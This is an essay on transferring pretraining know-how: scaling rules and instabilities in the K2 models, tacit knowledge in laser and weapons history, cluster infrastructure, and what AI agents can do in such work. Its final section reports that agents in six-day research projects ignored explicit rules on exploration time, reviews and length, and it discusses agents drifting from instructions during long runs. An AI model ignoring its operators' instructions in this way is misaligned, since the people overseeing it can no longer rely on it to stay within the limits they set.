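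For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, at several sizes. It kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant and tried a range of learning rates on each. The best rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A model four times as large should train at half the learning rate. For mixture-of-experts models, the team counted only the parameters used for each token, which is 23.6 billion for its 375-billion-parameter flagship. Applying this rule to the smallest model's rate of 0.0008 gives about 0.00015 for the flagship, and the team used 0.00014.

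The evidence for treating the two kinds of model alike is thin. In a separate test, the team raised the number of experts from 4 to 128 in small six-layer models. The best learning rates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.01 without a clear trend, but batch size and run length also varied. This threefold spread is large, given that the rule changes the learning rate only about fivefold between the smallest model and the flagship.

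Another method, μParam, divides a layer's learning rate by its width relative to a small reference model, so that the best setting stays the same as models get wider. The K2 Team's rule also divides the rate by the width when the number of layers is fixed, because $N$ then grows with the square of the width. When Wortsman and colleagues tested μParam, the best rate stayed the same, but the models didn't reach a lower loss or tolerate a wider range of rates.

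The K2 Team chose its batch size in a similar way. It first aimed for 67 million tokens per batch, close to the 63 million of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a similar training budget. To test this, it scaled the batch down with the square root of the number of training tokens and compared the result with a batch half as large. It did this on three small models and tried nine learning rates for each setting:

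| Model width | Scaled-down batch (tokens) | Change in training loss from halving it | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4 million | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| 640 | 1.7 million | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| 768 | 2.1 million | −3.4% | −0.4% |

The team then halved the flagship's batch to 34 million tokens. This was a long extrapolation because, by the square-root rule, the test models trained on only about 7 to 15 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the flagship. The gain on held-out text was small.

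A single small test can be misleading. The K2 Team compared three data mixes and predicted that the best one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction-style data help small models quickly but soon stop adding much, whereas larger models keep learning from web text. The team made its prediction by fitting a trend across small models of several sizes. It did not train a 32-billion-parameter model on each mix, so the reversal remains a prediction, and the predicted gap is only about two points on the benchmark average.

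The best evidence that the settings carried over comes from four models of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted the result against progress through the run. The curves nearly coincide. Dividing by the final loss guarantees that they meet at the end, but not that they match earlier in the run.

Such a curve could help a new team that has no earlier model of its own for comparison. If the loss of a new run followed a different shape, the team would have reason to look for a bug. But the team would have to estimate the final loss during the run, and a bug that raised the loss by the same percentage throughout would not change the shape.

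### Raising the learning rate instead of the size

A small model at a very high learning rate can fail in the same way as a large model at a normal one. This is how Wortsman and colleagues, in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced growing attention scores and drifting output logits. They trained each model at seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and summarized the results as

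$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \big[\min(L(\eta), L_0) - L_{\text{best}}\big]$$

Here $L(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest final loss, and $L_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. The score is 0 if a model reaches the same final loss at every rate, and about 2.1 if it reaches a loss of 3 at five of seven rates and ends above its starting loss of 10.4 at the other two.

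The researchers also predicted a failure. Every run whose largest attention score had passed 10,000 went on to diverge. They fitted a curve to the scores at step 2,000 against model size, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, the score was close to the prediction and the model diverged. Even if that run had lasted its full 100,000 steps, it would have needed less than 0.1% of the arithmetic used to train OPT-175B.

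"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" identifies another problem from trends in small models. Gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and in the largest tests they approached AdamW's constant $\epsilon$. Once $\sqrt{v}$, AdamW's running estimate of gradient size, is no larger than $\epsilon$, updates are at most half their normal size, and the model learns more slowly without any error message. Lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, though that test used an extreme learning rate of 0.3.

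A newcomer team could run tests like these on a modest number of GPUs, so it could learn at least part of what people learn from large runs without doing one. But the researchers knew to record attention scores and output logits because Google's developers had already had trouble with them in large runs. Only the problem with $\epsilon$ was first found in the small models. The experiments also leave out the sudden loss spikes that caused most of the K2 Team's rollbacks.

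### Where the rules failed

The K2 Team's six models are a good test of how widely such rules apply. Four trained stably, but the 7-billion-parameter model and the flagship needed rollbacks several times as often as the others. The table compares possible explanations. I calculated the spike rates, which include discarded branches, and most of the other ratios from the published settings.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Layers | $\eta\sqrt{N}$ (N in billions) | $\tau\sqrt{\text{tokens per parameter}}$ | Normalization group | Spikes per 100,000 steps |
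|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 0.00075 | 1.6 | 1,536 | 11 |
| 3.7 | 36 | 0.00078 | 2.9 | 1,280 | 21 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.00079 | 2.8 | 1,024 | 46 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.00085 | 2.6 | 1,280 | 10 |
| 36 (experts) | 48 | 0.00086 | 2.6 | 1,280 | 3 |
| 375 (experts) | 61 | 0.00068 | 5.5 | 6,144 | 127, then 45 |

The third column would be constant if the team had followed its learning-rate rule exactly. The flagship model has the lowest value and the 7-billion-parameter model has a middle value, so neither had an unusually high learning rate for its size.

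Any of three other differences could have contributed to the flagship's spikes. The fourth column concerns $\tau$, the share of a run over which weight decay lets old parameter values fade. The team scaled $\tau$ by a common rule for the four models that shared 22 trillion tokens, and the flagship's value is about twice theirs. The flagship also had the largest batch, and it lacked grouped normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers in smaller groups so that no single number can become very large. The team credits this technique with making its other models more stable.

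None of them explains the instability of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its batch size and $\tau$ were in line with those of the stable models, and its normalization groups were the smallest of all. Wortsman and colleagues found that extra layers make a model more sensitive to the learning rate than extra width does, but this model has no more layers than the 3.7-billion-parameter one. It also trained on the same batches as the 32-billion-parameter model, so the text alone can't be the cause.

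The K2 Team gives no explanation either. The next smaller and larger models were stable under nearly the same recipe, so a successful 3.7-billion-parameter test run would have given no warning. The matching loss curves didn't reveal the problem because they omit discarded branches and show only every hundredth step. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run was also unexpectedly unstable, after stable runs at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

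Chance may have played a part, since the K2 Team trained each model only once. A second full run of the 7-billion-parameter model could test this, but it would take roughly twice as much computation as training OPT-175B, at about six operations per parameter per token. Resuming from a published checkpoint for 10,000 steps, with the text in a different order, would take less than 1% of the computation of a full run.

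## How much of the know-how is written down or built into software

An outsider could run that test only because the K2 Team published its checkpoints, code and logs. Much of what engineers know about pretraining is harder to access because it is in private notes or in people's heads. Sociologists have studied the same problem in laboratories since the 1970s, and their best-known case is a laser that physicists could not build from the published papers.

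### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it.

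Collins described one of the missing details in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. A long wire has high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, but the laser depends on very short pulses. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

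Information from an expert could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case.

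"Keep the wire short" is easy to write down, but scientists left it out of their papers because they didn't know it mattered. They left out other details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Knowledge that seems tacit to outsiders can therefore be a secret, or a fact that nobody has noticed yet.

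Collins's sample may also favour his conclusion. He found the laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser, which would miss a team that worked alone from the literature. To check for such teams, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. He found none, but of the seven laboratories he already knew about, the questionnaire located only three, the grant applications four and the citations one, so these methods could easily have missed another.

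He doesn't claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When he was writing, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from that article, and it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

A Nature editorial describes a missing detail that was harder to guess. Western physicists were trying to reproduce Russian measurements on sapphire cylinders that hung from fine threads. A Russian paper mentioned a fatty film on the thread but not where it came from. The physicists struggled with various lubricants for years before they realized that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

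### Whether a technology can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design depends on skills that designers pass on in person, those skills could disappear when the last designers retire. A later generation would have the documents but would still have to reinvent part of the work.

Their evidence, which MacKenzie also sets out in *Knowing Machines*, starts with how badly the first project's planners underestimated the task. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, its technical staff was around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. This is good evidence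 that knowing the physics was not enough. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit, since much of the new work could have produced ordinary written results.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers were emphatic that computer simulations did not replace human judgement. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that only about 50 people had this judgement even at the height of the Cold War, and that training one took roughly ten years. Experts have an obvious reason to think they are irreplaceable, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the history.

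The argument also draws on attempts to copy the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American design in 1945, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that producing the material for the bomb took a massive effort in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore can't be taken as a measure of missing skill.

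Dennis adds the case of Livermore, a second American laboratory, set up in 1952. Its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, and their first two tests still failed. But they were trying new designs and materials, so the failures don't show that they would have failed to copy an old design.

The most obvious objection is that five more countries later tested nuclear weapons. MacKenzie calls the evidence suggestive but "not conclusive", and concedes that newcomers can bring relevant skills from neighbouring fields and might find simpler routes. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme but leads to delays, higher costs and more early failures.

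*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes one such delay. Iranian engineers had plenty of written information about their centrifuges but lacked one small detail about how to handle the parts. They worked it out by trial and error, losing some machines and probably a few weeks. Carrigan also found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own citizens rather than hired foreign experts. Many of these citizens had first trained in foreign laboratories, so they had not learned everything from documents.

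An American experiment came closer to testing whether documents alone are enough. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but they never had to build the bomb. They had no experienced colleagues to ask for advice, but when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and anonymous weapons designers worked out the result.

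### How pretraining differs

Laser builders had to reproduce an object from a description, whereas a pretraining team can download the training program itself. If the program depends on a detail like the short wire in the laser, the copy includes that detail too, whether or not anyone knows it matters. This removes one class of the problems Collins found.

Software can't capture all of the know-how, because some of it depends on the machines the software runs on. Foreman separates the lessons of Argonne's runs into those that carry over to other sites and models and those that a team has to work out again for each configuration. The first group includes keeping spare nodes, testing every software update, and judging a model by its test scores as well as its loss. The second includes the settings for communication between GPUs, the decision whether to compile the model into faster code, and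 the stability of the optimizer at the limits of 16-bit numbers. Publishing the settings in the second group mainly helps people with the same machines.

Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and a new employee only has to learn to use it. Some of the skill in pretraining has also been built into tools, but less evenly.

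### Logbooks, playbooks, full releases and tools

The public material on pretraining comes in four main forms:

| Form | Examples | What a newcomer gets | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook | OPT-175B, BLOOM, Marin | Problems in the order they arose, and what people tried | Evidence that the same remedy would work elsewhere |
| Playbook | Hugging Face's training guides, Argonne's slides | Rules, default values and common mistakes | The cases in which the rules fail |
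| Full release | K2-Horizon | The exact code, data, settings and intermediate models | Many of the reasons |
| Tool | PyTorch's loss scaling, Argonne's job launcher | A remedy that works without being understood | Help with faults its developers didn't foresee |

The OPT-175B logbook is still unusual because its writers kept it while they were solving the problems it describes. Meta released it with all its other notes on the model's development. Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), explains that the notes show how much human work a run takes when the machines or the training become unstable. It names about a dozen people involved in the work, including its authors. Before the release, anyone who wanted to know what those weeks were like had to ask one of them.

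A full release lets readers look for things that the team missed and that a logbook would therefore omit. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Of these, 70 checkpoints and 14 logs are from the unstable 7-billion-parameter model. The K2 Team did not include the data for the later training stages, but released the programs that can regenerate it.

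The amount of material makes the relevant part hard to find. A newcomer with a diverging loss needs the one passage in 58 logs that resembles the problem. Someone who has seen the problem before would know what to search for.

When know-how is built into a tool, users don't have to find or understand it. For example, someone who trains in FP16 with PyTorch's loss scaling doesn't need to know why small gradients vanish. This becomes a disadvantage when the tool fails, because its users may never have learned what it did.

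### From manual restarts to a launch option

Replacing failed machines is one remedy that has moved from manual work into software. Engineers on the OPT-175B run removed faulty machines and restarted the job by hand. Argonne's team later put the same routine into a shell script, then moved it into ezpz, its public job launcher, where it is now an option called "auto-retry".

In Foreman's example, a job reserves 522 nodes, trains on 512 and keeps ten as spares. When the job stops, the launcher classifies the reason. If the time slot has run out, the launcher exits. If a node has failed, the launcher finds the node's name in the log, swaps in a spare and restarts the job. If two attempts in a row end before the first training step, the launcher treats this as a configuration error and stops retrying.

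That last rule would probably have cut short Lablup's hours of retries over expired licences, but it would not have ended the K2 Team's repeated restarts from one checkpoint, because each attempt completed some training steps before the loss spiked.

The option also turns on a hang detector, which reflects a lesson from an earlier failure. One of Argonne's jobs stopped making progress at step 803, but its heartbeat, a regular signal that the program was still running, continued. The communication library did not enforce the time limit the team had set, so a hang like this could use up the rest of the job's time slot. The launcher now monitors the program's output instead of the heartbeat and stops the program if it prints nothing for a set time.

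One Friday evening in May 2026, while nobody was watching, a training job stopped producing output after step 37. The launcher waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced a node and started a second attempt four seconds after the stop. The second attempt ran for 21 minutes, until the time slot ended, and reached step 296.

The restart worked, but that doesn't show that the launcher found the fault. The log contained no error message, so the launcher replaced the first node in the job without any evidence that it was faulty. The restart alone may have fixed the hang. If another node caused the hang, it stayed in the job and could have caused the same problem later. An engineer might have made the same guess, but would have known it was a guess. The wait for output also lasted longer than the training that followed, so a shorter limit on that wait would have saved more time than a faster restart.

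Foreman's slides end with a command meant to combine all these protections, but it can't be used as printed. It includes both the auto-retry option and a separate retry option, although an earlier slide describes them as mutually exclusive, and it has comments where the shell would cut the command short. Anyone used to the command line could fix this in minutes, and so could most current AI systems. Collins's physicists had to phone the authors about doubts this small, whereas a program usually rejects a wrong command at once.

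### What cost Argonne's team time

Argonne's staff know supercomputers very well, but they had to build much of their training system without a leading laboratory's software. Their experience shows what such a team still has to learn by encountering problems itself.

Some problems occurred before training began. Loading PyTorch in Python requires opening or looking up thousands of small files. This takes seconds on a laptop, but when about 50,000 processes do it at once, they overload the server that tracks where the files are. Copying the files to each node separately took one to two hours on more than 256 nodes. The team now copies them to a few nodes, each of which passes them on to others as soon as it has them.

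Foreman describes the time this takes as growing with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so that each doubling should add about the same number of seconds. The measurements don't fit that description. Copying took 174 seconds on 512 nodes, 255 on 1,024, 421 on 2,048 and 751 on 4,096, so each doubling added about twice as much as the one before. A straight line fits these figures almost exactly:

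$$T \approx 90 + 0.16\,N \ \text{seconds}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes. As with the laser, the tool works well even though its developers are partly wrong about why. It takes under 13 minutes for the whole machine, which is far better than hours. But a team that used the explanation to plan for a cluster ten times as large would expect a delay of perhaps a quarter of an hour and get one of nearly two hours.

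Upstage's data loading had also been slow because small requests overloaded such a server. The two teams used different storage systems, and the requests came from different parts of the program, so a search for "slow data loading" might not have turned up advice about Python imports. A reader would have to recognize that the two problems had the same cause.

Another problem came from a standard improvement, saving checkpoints in the background. Argonne's team tried it because saving a checkpoint of their 20-billion-parameter model stopped training for 23.6 seconds. The first version let every process write at the same time. On 512 or more nodes, this traffic competed with the exchange of gradients on the same network and crashed the job. With a limit on how many processes write at once, background saving works and stops training for only 5.4 seconds. Most introductions to the subject recommend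 background saving, but the need for a limit is easy to miss until a job is large enough to fail without one.

Argonne's team maintains its own version of a public training library and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these changes could have subtly altered the training. After each merge, an automatic test runs 50 steps and checks that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use match the earlier version exactly. The test lets anyone check for a problem that an experienced engineer might worry about.

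Foreman's slides recommend finding the learning rate with a short series of test steps at different rates and choosing one safely below the point where the loss blows up. He describes this as a precaution that takes little compute, but its failure on the 80-billion-parameter model was the lesson that used the most. Every learning rate chosen this way failed within about the first dozen steps, and the attempt with one optimizer alone used about 6,100 node-hours, or roughly 12 hours on 512 nodes. Foreman suggests a longer warmup, gradient clipping and a different way of splitting the model, but the table of current runs still lists this one as failed. To his credit, he reports the failure in the same document as the rule, which makes the slides more useful, if less persuasive.

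### What the records leave out

Reports usually give the settings of a run but not why the team chose them. *K2-V2* explains more than most. A formula gave a batch size of 1,136 sequences, but the K2 Team used 1,200 because that suited its hardware. It chose the peak learning rate by looking at similar runs, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and then checked it against its own small tests. Without these explanations, a reader might mistake 1,200 for a finding about batch size and miss that the team based its learning rate partly on Meta's.

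The report also describes a plan the team later dropped, which was to let the learning rate fall to zero. In tests with a 257-million-parameter model, this gave a validation loss of 2.815, compared with 2.845 when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. The team planned the main run accordingly, but changed the plan when progress stalled at very low learning rates. If the report had given only the final schedule, readers would not have learned that the small test was misleading.

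Labs never publish most of the options they reject. Meta AI noted in its announcement that research and development can take ten times as much computing as the final training run. In such a case, the run described in the paper uses about 9% of the total, and the rest goes to experiments that readers mostly don't see. Some of these would be of no use to anyone else, but a newcomer could learn from others which attractive ideas to avoid.

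Failed runs are also underrepresented, because teams normally write a report when they have a model to release. The many failures recorded in the public logbooks are ones the team overcame. Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model is one of the few public examples of a large run that had not recovered when its developers described it. Published reports therefore tend to make pretraining look easier than it is, and they offer newcomers little advice on when to abandon a run.

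The largest gap in the written record is at the leading laboratories. According to *K2-V2*, their data, infrastructure settings and training dynamics have increasingly become "black boxes". *K2-Horizon* adds that even developers who release a model's weights rarely release its data, its intermediate states or the decisions behind it. The K2 Team has an interest in making these claims, since openness is its main selling point.

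The complaint is less true of hardware. Reports from 2026 by Meta and by the developers of MiMo-V2.6 and Beam describe the faults that interrupted their jobs. Companies may find it easier to publish these details because describing a broken network card reveals little about how to make a better model. A newcomer reading recent reports can therefore learn more about keeping a cluster running than about choosing a data mix or preventing loss spikes.

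It is hard to know how much the unpublished know-how would help. The leading laboratories may have reliable fixes for problems that still puzzle everyone else, or they may mostly have better measurements and more practice at trial and error. The GPT-4.5 bug slightly supports the second possibility, because its real cause got the fewest votes when OpenAI's team voted on what was causing it.

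## What AI agents can do of this work

If the leading laboratories are ahead mainly because they have better measurements and more practice at trial and error, AI agents might catch up quickly. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. It does best when each attempt is quick and a program can score the result. Timing a faster version of a program can take minutes, but checking whether a fix has stopped loss spikes can take most of a day on a thousand GPUs.

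Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are reporting on systems they sell. Outsiders have run fewer tests, mostly with small models and a few GPUs.

### Writing and speeding up training code

The evidence is strongest for coding. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

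Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Code for a large run usually has much less room for improvement. An A100 GPU can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the GPUs that trained OPT-175B each performed 147 trillion. Perfect code could therefore have made that run only about 2.1 times as fast without changing the arithmetic.

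The test resembles the part of Upstage's work that needed only one node, such as removing unnecessary padding and 32-bit calculations. An agent that works on one small model can't discover that a 60-node job runs faster when the nodes are split into groups of ten.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a longer and less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each, with $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both, but the agents had done all the engineering. They wrote the code, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that operated them. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand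 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Each project used hundreds of GPU-hours, which is tiny by pretraining standards. At Llama 3's failure rate, a project of 500 GPU-hours has about a 1% chance of an unexpected interruption, so these agents probably never had to deal with a broken GPU.

Agents also miss bugs. Anthropic calculated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. An error that causes no visible incident and only makes a model learn less well, such as SmolLM3's repeated random seeds, could be harder to spot.

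### Choosing settings

Agents can search for good settings when they can run many trials. Kirgis and colleagues list two such projects from 2026. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small transformer and checks whether the result improves. In the other, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for better ways to train NanoGPT, a compact program for models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2, and reported that the agents beat the human baseline. GPT-2, released in 2019, had at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OPT-175B.

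An agent could run the K2 Team's small-model tests in the same way and fit a trend to the results, but the final setting has to work at full size, where the team gets one attempt. A long search can make this harder, because the best result may be partly due to chance. If an agent tries 100 equally good settings once each, and chance moves the final loss by a standard deviation of 0.01, the best result will look about 0.025 better than it really is. The agent needs to repeat that run to detect the error.

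Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

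The agents in the comparison also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the humans, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Although the project did not involve learning rates, its outcome resembled that of Argonne's short learning-rate test, whose results did not hold for the 80-billion-parameter model.

### Diagnosing faults

The most relevant public case of an agent diagnosing a fault is also from Anthropic. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

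This example is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic also reports Claude's overall success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and the tasks changed over time.

The fault also suited an agent because Claude could reproduce it reliably. If one of 64 settings causes a crash at every launch, an agent can test half of the remaining settings at a time and identify the faulty one in six launches. If the crash occurs in only one launch out of ten, the agent needs 29 launches without a crash to be 95% sure that the half it is testing is harmless. Six rounds could then take up to 174 launches, and Claude's speed at reading and typing would do little to shorten them.

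OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers weaker evidence from more people. Staff say coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Questions in a main support channel have fallen too. These declines suggest that the agents solve many routine problems, but they don't show how often the agents succeed, and the people asking are experienced enough to reject a bad answer.

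In one of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent fixed this without help. But no public benchmark seems to test whether agents can find a slow node, a hang without an error message, or a GPU that occasionally multiplies incorrectly.

Such a benchmark would also have to specify what the agent can see. An agent with only the training logs would have been as stuck as Upstage's engineers were over their eight-hour startup, but one that also had the storage measurements might have found the cause faster than they did.

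### Watching a run for weeks

The usual measure of how long agents can work is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human needs rather than how long the agent takes. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code, takes them about eight hours. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

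A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The older Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At the same ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about an hour and a half at 80%. The drop may be smaller for newer models.

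Watching a training run is mostly waiting, with many short decisions in between, rather than one long task. An agent that checked a 60-day run every half hour would make 2,880 checks. If it wrongly restarted the job at 1% of them, and each restart took 17 minutes, it would waste about eight hours, or 0.6% of the run. A fairly unreliable agent could therefore do this job if it could only restart the run, but it would need to be much more reliable if it could also delete checkpoints.

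It is less clear whether an agent would stick to its instructions for two months. In the six-day projects, which are among the longest public tests, the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how many pages to write. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could see how much money and time they had left, yet finished with over half of the model budget unspent.

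During a pretraining run, an agent that drifted in this way might stop keeping every twentieth checkpoint, and nobody would notice until the team needed one. Engineers can prevent this lapse by putting the rule into a script that the agent can't change. They can do the same for restarts, as the K2 Team did with its loss monitor. The agent would then only have to handle the events that the scripts don't cover, which are also the hardest.

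OpenAI reports that its researchers used agents much more for monitoring runs in August 2026 than in January. It measured use by counting the tokens that agents produced, so the increase shows that agents do this work but not how well they do it.

### Judging when to roll back

The closest test of this skill comes from Anthropic, which picked 129 moments in recorded research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for instance while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's or the AI's next step was better. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

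These were moments at which the human was already known to have chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly in a share $q$ of all such moments, the model would have the better suggestion in a share of

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

This reaches 50% only when $q$ is about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would do better than these researchers overall only if they were wrong about two thirds of the time. The model would compare better with newcomers, who would be wrong more often than Anthropic's staff.

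Kirgis and colleagues found a related weakness. Their two agents started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too early. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the resulting papers were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of questioning their approach.

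Going back to an earlier checkpoint is a much smaller decision than restarting a research project, and a program can make it in routine cases. Marin's decision to give up on clipping and change the attention layers is closer to what these agents failed to do. The signs that clipping had failed were clear enough, but someone had to decide to stop refining it.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build from published logs. Researchers could give an agent the K2-Horizon record up to a spike and ask how far back it would restart training. They could then check its answer against the later attempts, which show which choices worked. The test would soon lose its value because new models will have been trained on the report, so unpublished logs would work better.

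### Repairing equipment

Agents can't make physical repairs, but if a cloud provider handles those, the remaining work is mostly diagnosis and correspondence. When a node fails with a clear error code, an agent can send the code to the provider and continue the job on a spare. A slow node that passes the provider's own tests is harder, because the customer has to show that the node is delaying the job. An agent could collect step times from every machine and write a persuasive request, but it would first have to suspect the node.

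Renting also makes customers dependent on the provider, which decides how soon to replace a node and which storage and network measurements they can see. The provider can also cut a customer off, which matters more for an AI system without an owner than for an ordinary company.

### How far to trust the laboratories' figures

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as information the public needs. The company rated its research tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level 4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.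 No area has reached level 5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index is a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so the share for running large training jobs could be much higher or lower.

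A figure from OpenAI is better evidence of how agents would manage alone. In the six months before its September post, over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, and some researchers may have changed their minds about what they wanted. But researchers probably chose tasks they expected agents to be able to do.

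Employees' estimates are the least reliable evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, in part because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most recent independent evidence on the subject, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about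 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and noted that its index may exaggerate the gain because it covers easily checked tasks.

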